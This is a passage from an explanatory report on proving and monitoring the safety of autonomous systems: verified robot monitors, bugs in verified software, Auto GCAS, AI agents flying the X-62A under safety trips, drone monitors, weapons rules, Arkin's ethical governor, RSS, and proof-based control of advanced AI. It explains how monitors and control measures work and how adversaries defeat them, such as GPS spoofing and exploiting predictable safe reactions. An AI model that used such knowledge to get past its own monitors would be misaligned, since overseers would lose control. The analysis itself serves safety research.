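2. VeriPhy uses the ModelPlex method described earlier to derive a program that monitors an untrusted controller and the sensor readings, with stopping as the fallback.
3. It replaces exact numbers with ranges that a computer can store, so rounding can't make an unsafe command pass. If the robot is 5.50 centimetres away and the required distance is somewhere between 5.49 and 5.51, the answer is "unknown" and the robot stops.
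4. The CakeML compiler, which has its own correctness proof, turns the program into machine code.

The final theorem is that the robot stays safe as long as the program reports no mismatch between the model and the sensor readings, and the remaining assumptions hold. Bohrer and colleagues list what users must still trust, including the cores of two theorem provers, a hand-written parser, the software that settles questions of arithmetic, and some definitions translated by hand from one prover to another. VeriPhy also assumes that the untrusted controller cannot write to the monitor's memory, which a kernel such as seL4 could ensure.

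The drivers are a bigger concern for this robot. The proof assumes that they report the exact distance, but the robot's laser sensor can be off by 3 centimetres and detects obstacles only about 94% of the time. A driver that kept reporting the same plausible distance would also pass the monitor's checks.

Bohrer and colleagues also tested the physical robot with a faulty controller that sped up near an obstacle. The monitor intervened at about 4.6 centimetres, and the robot stopped at about 2.6. They had added a margin of roughly 3 centimetres for errors in sensing and braking, which the proof doesn't cover.

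### Where verified software still fails

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar keep data consistent across several computers, and all three have machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in these systems.

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces to unverified parts | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
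| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report that a false program was correct |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't forbid carrying out the same request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

Researchers confirmed that IronFleet's specification did not require protection against repeated requests. They disabled that protection by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug, because they had never meant the specification to include that guarantee.

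The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is good evidence for verification because they spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for such bugs. A year of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere.

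Their results suggest testing the interfaces hardest. They built a toolkit that does this, for example by duplicating network messages and interrupting disk writes, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. On a robot, the equivalent would be to delay, repeat and drop the sensor readings sent to the verified controller.

Tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, had given a similar result. Fisher and colleagues recount that random testing found 325 bugs in various C compilers. The few in CompCert were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. Testing found no errors in the verified part after six years of processor time.

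More recent work has found bugs in the same places. In 2026, a developer of the theorem prover Lean used an AI coding agent to write a data-compression library in about two months. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) explains the library's main theorem, which is that compressing and then decompressing any input under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports running the library 105 million times on generated inputs. This testing found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two bugs outside the proofs. One was a memory error in the runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses.

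The proof checker can be wrong too. In July 2026, somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel (the small program that checks its proofs) and an independent checker accepted it, and that another programmer traced the error to a kernel bug three days later. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept an implausibly short proof of that theorem. Such bugs matter most when a proof comes from a supplier who might exploit them. A second checker helps, but two checkers can accept the same false proof, as they did in the Collatz case.

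Some recent tools try to narrow the gap between models and code. *From Timed Automata to Go* combines verified code generation with monitors that run alongside older, unverified software. *Specula* (2026) starts from existing code, automatically building models of it and checking them. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 200 of them by model checking. This method is good at finding errors, but failing to find more doesn't prove that the code matches the model.

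### How long can a computation take?

CIRCA's plans and the stopping-distance rule both need an upper limit on how long the controller takes. An engineer can calculate this limit for a simple processor by adding up the time for each instruction along the slowest path through the program, but on a modern processor the time for an instruction depends on what the processor did before.

The main reason is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a controller reads 10,000 numbers, and each read takes 1 nanosecond from the cache or 100 from main memory. The reads take 10 microseconds in total if every number is in the cache and 1 millisecond if none are. Assuming that every read is slow gives a safe time limit but wastes most of the processor's speed. A tighter limit requires a proof about what the cache contains at each point in the program.

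Predicting how long a controller will take to run gets harder when processor cores share a cache and a connection to memory. A vision program on one core can slow the controller by pushing its data out of the shared cache, even if the operating system prevents the program from changing that data. An engineer who times the controller running alone won't see this delay. Engineers can reserve part of the cache for the controller, limit how much memory traffic other programs create, or switch off the other cores, but each of these reduces performance somewhat.

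seL4's developers calculated a sound worst-case time for the kernel itself, but every program that runs on it needs its own. Bohrer and colleagues measured their robot's control cycle at 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent getting distance readings through Python. A measured maximum is not a proved one. If one cycle took 400 milliseconds, the robot could travel 10 centimetres before its next decision, nearly twice the 5.5 that the rule allows for. The monitor checks the elapsed time, but only at the end of the cycle, when the robot may already have hit something.

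### When the hardware is wrong

A processor can fail because its design is wrong or because a particular chip malfunctions while running, and proof can address the first problem. *Granite* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof that a processor design carries out part of the RISC-V instruction set correctly and leaks no more information than its specification allows. Users don't have to trust the circuit design, but they must still trust the roughly 700-line specification, the model of memory, the proof checker, and the program that exports the design for manufacture.

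No proof about a design can stop radiation or a worn-out part from flipping a bit in a finished chip. Suppose the monitor on the small robot approves a speed of 100 millimetres per second. If the bit worth 128 flips before the command reaches the motors, the robot drives at 228. This is below its top speed, so a simple range check would accept it. A flipped bit in the kernel's records of which program may use which memory could also break the isolation that seL4's developers proved.

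Engineers deal with such faults by adding redundancy. Error-correcting memory typically repairs a single flipped bit in each block of data. Two processors can run the same program and stop the machine if their answers differ, but an aircraft in flight usually needs a third processor, so that the two that agree can keep running.

The guarantee then depends on how often the processors fail together. If each of two processors fails in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which meets the aviation target of once in a billion hours. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 10 million hours, they will fail together at least that often, which is 100 times as often as the target allows.

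## What have military aircraft and drones shown about guarded autonomy?

A failure rate such as one hour in 100,000 has to come from experience with real machines. The US Air Force has some, having flown an automatic safeguard in its fighters since 2014 and let AI agents fly a modified F-16 since 2022. Most of what it has published about them is a record of tests and of pilots saved, so what they show about guarded autonomy depends on how much such a record can support.

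### A safeguard that waits

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a form of runtime assurance in which the main controller is a human pilot. Pilots sometimes black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target until it is too late to climb. As Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, the system works in five steps:

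1. It predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude.
2. It compares that path with a stored digital map of the terrain.
3. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act.
4. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it hands control back.

Because the recovery manoeuvre is fixed, a computer can work out in advance how much height it will use. In a simple model, an aircraft dives at an angle θ and a constant speed v, then pulls up at n g. Before it is level, it loses this much height:

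(v²/g) × ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1))

In a 60-degree dive at 250 m/s, an aircraft needs about 750 metres of height to pull out at 5 g. If it first spends two seconds rolling upright, it falls another 430 metres, so the recovery has to begin about 1,180 metres above the ground. These figures are illustrative, and the real system uses detailed data on the aircraft's performance. The recovery height serves the same purpose as the ground robot's braking distance and depends on a similar assumption, in this case that the aircraft can pull 5 g. An aircraft that could pull only 4 g would need about 980 metres to pull out, or 1,410 metres including the roll, so it would hit the ground if it began its recovery at 1,180 metres.

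Shapiro describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds, and it was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the system pulled it up. The instructor, watching from another jet, could not tell whether the system or the student had pulled up. The cockpit recording later showed that it was the system.

The system has three requirements, in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which means never losing control of the aircraft or exceeding the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, attacks on ground targets or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions.

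Proving that the aircraft never hits the ground would mean putting the last requirement first, and the easiest way to satisfy it would be to pull up early. But in the dive above, the pilot loses 217 metres of usable height for each second of extra caution. Pilots, who lose the system's protection if they switch it off, resisted it at first because they feared nuisance alerts and didn't want to give up control, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees.

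Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment, and the pilot can override it. As a result, it isn't guaranteed to prevent every collision. For example, if clearing a ridge would take a harder pull than the aircraft can withstand, the first requirement prohibits the system from commanding that pull.

### Saves without a denominator

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An undated Lockheed Martin page, *Auto GCAS*, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The highest aircraft count, 12 F-16s and three F-22s, comes from a news article, EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*.

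These are good reasons to install the system, but they don't measure its reliability. A count of saves leaves out how often the system should have acted and didn't, and how many hours the aircraft flew. Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of an accident study that also left out flying hours. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data and added the flying hours. Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

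Shapiro's evidence that the safeguard itself works comes from tests rather than a proof. By autumn 2010, the laboratory had evaluated 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures.

The system also covers only one kind of crash, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those deaths. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 73.5% of all F-16 pilot deaths. It would not prevent the other 74% of aircraft losses, which include mid-air collisions. The developers built a separate system, Auto ACAS, for mid-air collisions and then combined it with Auto GCAS.

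### The X-62A, with a pilot as the backup

The roles are reversed on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, where an AI agent flies the aircraft and a human pilot guards against its mistakes. The X-62A also has safety trips, which disconnect an experimental controller when the aircraft crosses a preset limit.

AI agents flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that one group of agents fought a simulated opponent at long range and another fought simulated opponents at close range. Engineers could switch agents in minutes. An official on the project said the design of the safety trip system was key to letting the team change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours.

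The agents had learned by flying billions of simulated fights. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so an agent could win with a turn that would have broken a real F-16. The developers added the rule before live flights began.

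In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against crewed F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI at any time, but they never had to during the dogfights. The Air Force has kept the results of the dogfights classified.

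The next agent learned to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes how students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew it on the X-62A for more than 100 test points. The missile was simulated, according to AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026). Lockheed Martin says it also tried monitors that compare the agent's behaviour in the air with its behaviour in simulation. These monitors test the assumption that what the agent learned in simulation carries over to flight.

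Two more programmes flew in April 2026. In the first, HAVE HEAT, the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, human operators had locked on to the target in the earlier dogfights, but this time the AI did so itself. A perception error could now send the aircraft after the wrong object.

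The second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested safety rules meant to keep an agent within limits set by the user. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, doesn't say how often these rules intervened or whether an agent ever got past them. More elaborate X-62A tests are due to resume in early 2027, after the aircraft gets a new radar.

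### What a clean record can show

If a system has a chance p of failing in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n trials with no failures, which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Record | Trials | Failure rate it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A flights up to and including the dogfights | 21 | 13% |
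| X-62A intercepts of the T-38 | 27 | 10.5% |
| Auto GCAS test recoveries | 1,670 | 0.18%, or 1 in 557 |

The table's entry for the X-62A rests on two favorable assumptions. The first is that the aircraft attempted 27 intercepts and completed them all, but Lockheed Martin gives only the number completed, so the success rate is unknown. The second is that every trial tested the same system, but an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software changed for each of the 21 flights. If the final version flew only three times, those flights can't rule out a failure rate of 63%.

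Nobody used the safety switch, which is some evidence about the AI but not about whether the switch and the pilot would have prevented a crash. If 1,200 miles per hour was the aircraft's closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from each other at 2,000 feet, which left a pilot very little time to notice a bad turn, disconnect the AI and steer away. The Auto GCAS tests are better evidence of whether a safeguard works because they triggered it 1,670 times.

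Kohler writes that the dogfights proved it is possible to use this kind of AI safely in aviation. The flights support that claim, since a few successes are enough to show that something is possible. Showing that failures are rare takes far more flights. The Air Force would need about 300,000 flights of an unchanged system without a failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 flights.

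A proof could make the tests more useful. If engineers prove that a recovery works whenever the aircraft starts high enough, can pull at least 5 g and measures its position to within a stated error, they can focus the tests on whether those conditions hold. Every ordinary flight provides data on navigation error, whereas near-crashes are rare. The engineers would still need a great deal of data to show that the failure rate is very low, but they could collect it without waiting for crashes.

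### Monitors for aircraft with nobody on board

The Air Force is developing uncrewed fighters called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will manoeuvre on their own while taking direction from crewed jets. They will have no safety pilot, so software has to do that job.

Shield AI, an American defence company, is building a monitor for Hivemind, its autonomous flight software. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), the company's own account, describes the monitor as sitting between Hivemind and the aircraft's flight controls and intervening if a command would endanger the flight. Shield AI is developing the monitor with a firm led by Mark Skoog, who spent decades at NASA developing automatic collision avoidance and was one of the main advocates of Auto GCAS.

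Logan reports three flight tests in 2025:

| Month | Aircraft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June | Cessna 170, a light aeroplane | The system gave "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain |
| August | Small remote-controlled aircraft | Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain, and the system intervened |
| November | Bearhawk 5, a light aeroplane | The system handled four kinds of encounter with other aircraft, and one with traffic on one side and terrain on the other |

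In the last case, the system chose a left turn and a climb that avoided both dangers, as an integrated safeguard is meant to.

The company says it wants the monitor to work on everything from small drones to Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The three aircraft it flew are slow and light, so these tests provide little evidence of how the monitor would perform on a jet pulling 5 g. Logan describes testing and plans for certification but no formal proof. The company intended to offer the monitor to customers by mid-2026.

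In the November tests, the system used ADS-B, a radio signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its own position, to locate other aircraft. This is reasonable for avoiding airliners, but an enemy aircraft can stay silent or broadcast a false position. Logan says the next version will deal with aircraft that don't cooperate, including those that are detected late or manoeuvre unexpectedly.

### What an enemy changes

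An enemy can choose which assumption to break and when, unlike a chance event such as a floor getting wet. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts failures caused by an enemy among those that designers must minimise. The causes it lists include jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and interference with the supply chain.

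| Enemy action | Assumption it attacks | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming GPS | The aircraft has a current position | The monitor can't tell which commands are safe |
| Spoofing GPS with false signals | The position is accurate | The monitor compares the path with the wrong terrain |
| Launching a decoy | Each detected object is what it appears to be | The aircraft avoids or attacks the wrong thing |
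| Jamming the radio link | An operator can step in | The aircraft must decide alone or give up |

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* confirms that Auto GCAS depends on GPS and a terrain map. Suppose an aircraft is flying level towards a ridge at 250 m/s, and false GPS signals place it a kilometre behind its true position. The recovery then starts four seconds late. If the signals place it a kilometre ahead, the recovery starts four seconds early and may lift the aircraft into view of enemy radar. An attacker can do this without breaking into the software, so the isolation that protected the Little Bird helicopter would not help.

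Engineers can compare GPS with an inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's accelerations and receives no outside signals. A sudden jump of a kilometre in the GPS position would then stand out. If an attacker shifts the position slowly, the error is harder to distinguish from the inertial system's normal drift. A second GPS receiver may not help, because the same false signal can affect both.

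In one respect, though, a worst-case proof suits combat better than a test record does, because it covers every enemy move that the model allows, including those nobody thought to test. If the model's only assumption about a hostile drone is that it can't exceed 60 m/s, the proof holds for every path the drone could fly within that limit. The proof no longer applies if the enemy builds a faster drone.

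### Reactions that an enemy can use

An enemy can exploit a predictable safe reaction without violating any assumption behind the safety guarantee. The simulated attack aircraft controlled by CIRCA released chaff whenever enemy radar detected them. An enemy who knew this rule could switch a radar on and off until the aircraft ran out of chaff, then fire a missile.

Similarly, if a drone always turns away from approaching aircraft, an enemy could use a few cheap drones to steer it off course. The drone would hit nothing, so its collision-avoidance proof could remain valid, but it would never reach its target. The enemy would have defeated a liveness property by triggering the mechanism that protects a safety property.

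Designers can make this harder by having the safeguard choose at random among several safe reactions. Each reaction must still satisfy the proof, and near the edge of the safe set there may be only one that does. Designers can also include the enemy's trick in the model, but only if they anticipate it. For example, they can limit how much chaff the aircraft may use on one radar.

### When turning away is dangerous

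In combat, the usual safe defaults can put an aircraft in more danger. Circling gives the enemy time to aim, and always returning by the same route makes the aircraft easy to ambush.

Suppose an aircraft can escape an approaching missile by diving behind a ridge. The dive carries a 2% chance of hitting the ground, while staying high carries a 30% chance that the missile hits. A safeguard that considers only the ground will block the dive if its safety margin is large enough, leaving the aircraft with the greater risk. Including the missile in the specification would help, but there may be no command certain to avoid both dangers. The designer then has to choose which risk to accept. The order of the Auto GCAS requirements is one such choice, since it lets the pilot dive until the last moment.

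The 2023 directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements (attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack) to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", which would make the weapon useless.

The directive also requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it can't complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended. Jamming can block the operator's input, leaving the weapon able only to end the engagement. A drone searching for a tank can usually do that with no loss beyond the mission, but if a system defending a ship against incoming missiles does it, the crew may die.

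Drones increasingly have to work without an operator. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly select and attack targets by itself. Such a weapon can keep operating when its radio link is jammed, but an operator then can't correct its mistakes.

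### What the rules require

Standard F3269 from the standards body ASTM, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out a runtime assurance architecture for aircraft functions that developers did not build to traditional aerospace standards. ASTM presents this as an alternative to assuring the function at design time. AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) explains that the trusted parts face a stricter requirement, because each must meet the level of assurance required by a safety assessment. The standard also covers how to set the safe boundaries.

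The previous edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), applied only to unmanned aircraft and was meant to help applicants provide evidence to civil aviation authorities. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in June 2026. Shield AI says it is building its monitor to comply with that edition.

The second document, Directive 3000.09, governs weapons. It requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, so that there is "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It gives no number for sufficient confidence and doesn't require a mathematical proof. Several of its other provisions bear on the limits of testing:

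- After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. If the change creates a new operating state, that state may need its own tests.
- Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before use.
- A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.
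- The military must monitor for changes in the design or environment that call for more testing.

Under the countermeasures clause, approval, like a proof, can lapse when an assumption stops being true. The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft.

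These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed by late September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command that would begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

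Congress may put some of the requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill, approved by a Senate committee in June, that would make the review process a legal requirement. The bill would also require autonomous weapons to have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, and would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Combined with hours of use, that record could provide the totals needed to turn a list of saves into rates.

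The same bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill had not become law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the full Senate had not taken it up, that committee staff were negotiating a compromise with the House, and that the bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass a final version by 3 January 2027.

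## Can the rules that matter most be written as properties to prove?

None of those weapons rules requires a proof that a machine will obey the laws of war, and it isn't obvious what property such a proof would establish. An engineer can prove that a model of a drone always stays at least 30 metres from a person. For an armed drone, the rule against attacking civilians matters far more, but it is much harder to state mathematically.

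### From a distance to a civilian

"Stay 30 metres apart" translates directly into temporal logic:

**G** (distance between drone and person ≥ 30 m)

The distance can be calculated from two positions, and the model already describes how positions change. If the drone's measurements are never wrong by more than 2 metres, it can satisfy the rule by keeping a measured distance of at least 32 metres.

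"Do not attack civilians" looks just as easy. For every person x:

**G** ¬(Attack(x) ∧ Civilian(x))

The logic is no more complicated, but nothing in the model determines whether Civilian(x) is true. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces. They lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Whether somebody on a motorbike is taking part may depend on what message they are carrying and why, which a camera can't measure.

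Engineers can still get something provable:

1. They train a classifier to give each person a score between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the person resembles the combatants in its training data.
2. They replace "is not a civilian" with "has a score of at least 0.99".
3. They prove that the weapon never attacks anyone with a lower score.

The specification is now **G** (Attack(x) → score(x) ≥ 0.99). A monitor can enforce it with a single comparison, and the proof is short. However, the proof covers only the label, not whether the person is in fact a civilian. To recover the original rule, engineers have to assume that nobody with a score of 0.99 or more is a civilian. They can't allow for labelling errors with a margin, as they did with the distance, because a wrong label isn't off by a limited amount. A higher threshold may make mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out. The protocol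 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt, so somebody has to choose the threshold.

Even a low error rate can be misleading when civilians far outnumber combatants. Suppose the classifier gives a high score to 95% of combatants and to only one civilian in 1,000. In a town of 10,000 people that includes 50 combatants, about 47 combatants and 10 civilians get high scores. Roughly one in six of the people the weapon may attack is a civilian, even though the weapon always follows its rule, as the engineers proved.

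Networks that detect pedestrians have a similar gap between the label and the person, but people who look at the photograph will nearly always agree on the right answer. Two military lawyers might disagree about the motorbike even with a perfect view of it.

Engineers can avoid the classifier with a rule such as "never fire outside this stretch of sea". This rule is as exact as the 30-metre one, but it protects civilians only if the commander who drew the boundary was right that there were none inside it.

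### A governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who published a book on governing lethal behaviour in robots in 2009, made the best-known attempt to build the laws of war into a machine. He and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" with US Army funding. It sits between a robot's controller and its weapons, like the monitors in runtime assurance, and checks every proposed attack:

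1. It turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the robot's orders require the attack. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the option that would do the least unintended harm, then checks whether that much harm is acceptable for a target of this importance.

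When the governor blocks an attack, the robot goes back to its mission, and the planner receives the reason.

Arkin's team demonstrated a prototype on a simulated drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

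These scenarios were demonstrations, not proofs. An engineer could probably prove that the governor blocks every attack to which a listed prohibition applies, because that part is a small logic program. Such a proof would cover rules about places on a map very well, but rules about people less well. The mourners were saved by their location. If they had gathered in an open field inside the permitted zone, none of the three prohibitions that the team published for these scenarios would have applied.

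The governor also receives "the target has been identified" as an input. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research, and critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey have focused on it. They argue that sensors can't reliably distinguish civilians from combatants, and that the law provides no definition a programmer could use.

Arkin has replied that a robot doesn't have to be perfect, only better than human soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot first in self-defence, whereas a robot can hold its fire until the identification is more certain, because losing a robot is acceptable. He also expects better sensors and shared battlefield data to make identification possible. The self-defence argument is good, but it is weaker when the robot is protecting soldiers under attack, which his design allows, because waiting then puts people at risk. "Better than soldiers"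 is also a claim about error rates, so supporting it would require comparing robots and soldiers in similar fighting. A proof about the governor's logic would contribute little to that comparison.

Proportionality raises a different problem. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and neither side of that comparison has a unit. The prototype used a table:

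| Importance of target | Greatest harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The team described these entries as purely hypothetical. A program can apply the table without error, but whoever rates the target makes the moral decision. If an officer changes a rating from 2 to 3, a forbidden attack becomes permissible even though nothing on the ground has changed.

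Arkin answers that the search for less harmful options considers more alternatives than a typical soldier would. He also points out that a person still assigns the mission, as with a human soldier. Both replies are reasonable defences of the governor as an aid to human judgement, but neither shows that the judgement itself can be proved correct. When the technology writer Paul Hyman asked whether the US Defense Department would use the design, Arkin said he didn't know.

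### Making "drive carefully" exact

A vague duty, such as driving carefully, can sometimes be made precise. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for what a careful driver does. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires that a car never cause a crash. It doesn't require that the car never be in one, because no car can guarantee that. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with traffic on every side, can't escape if the driver behind fails to brake. RSS therefore needs an exact definition of blame.

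The definition starts with a safe following distance. A car is far enough behind another if the gap is at least

vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car, w the speed of the front car, ρ the response time, A the rear car's maximum acceleration before it responds, b the minimum braking it must then apply, and B the front car's maximum braking. The first three terms add up to the ground robot's stopping distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking to a stop.

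Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, A is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe gap is 40.4 metres.

After a crash, one can assign blame as follows:

1. Find the last moment before the crash when the cars were still a safe distance apart, either lengthwise or sideways.
2. Work out what each car had to do from then on. If the cars were in the same lane and the gap became too short, the rear car had to brake at b or more within the response time.
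3. Blame the car that didn't do it.

The sideways part covers drivers who cut in. Two cars in neighbouring lanes may be close together lengthwise because they are safely apart sideways. If one swerves into the other's lane, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the rules require the swerving car to stop moving across. If it keeps going and they crash, it is to blame, even though the other car hit it from behind.

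A car that always responds properly is therefore never to blame, and if every car does so, there are no crashes in the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove part of this, showing that cars following the rules don't collide lengthwise. The proof does not cover sideways movement. The researchers also compiled the model to Python and tested it in simulation, using monitors to check whether the cars behaved as the model allows.

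*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticizes the original RSS proposal for giving equations for the cars' motion but not stating the rules themselves in a logic, so nobody can derive the rules' consequences. The paper restates RSS as obligations and permissions. It also observes that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

If a regulator sets B at 6 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap falls from 40.4 metres to 32, and a car following at 35 metres obeys the rule instead of breaking it. The proof holds for either value, so it gives the regulator no basis for choosing between them.

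Blamelessness can also do little to protect a passenger. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops dead, a car following at exactly 40.4 metres will hit it at about 14 m/s, even though the rear driver did everything the rules required. The ground robot's "passive safety" also allowed collisions, but only while the robot was standing still.

RSS works because it uses measurable quantities, such as distances, speeds and braking rates, and because drivers roughly agree about who is at fault in a rear-end collision. The terms "civilian" and "excessive" don't reduce to measurements like these, and there is no similar agreement about how to apply them.

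### Could proofs control advanced AI?

Some researchers want to apply the same approach to AI systems far more capable than a car's controller. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI more intelligent than its supervisors, since even a superintelligent system "can't do what's provably impossible". People wouldn't need to understand the AI, because it would have to supply a proof with each program or design, and a small trusted checker would accept or reject that proof. Computer chips would run only programs with valid proofs.

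Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. They want proofs to stop the attack at every stage. The design software would block dangerous designs, the DNA synthesis machine would not make them, and the drones would not spread them.

David Dalrymple and colleagues gave a more general version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their scheme has three parts:

| Part | What it is | For a DNA synthesis machine |
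|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings | How a DNA sequence could come to harm people |
| Safety specification | A statement of which effects are acceptable | The risk of harmful use stays below a stated bound |
| Verifier | A program that produces a proof anyone can check | A certificate that a given sequence meets the bound |

This has the same structure as the ground robot's proof, but with a vastly larger model. The guarantee can be a probability. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, overestimate the danger.

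Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that the physical world is too complicated for such proofs. Engineers used formal verification on a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, which showed that the design was free of certain errors but not that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so such proofs don't address the other 80%.

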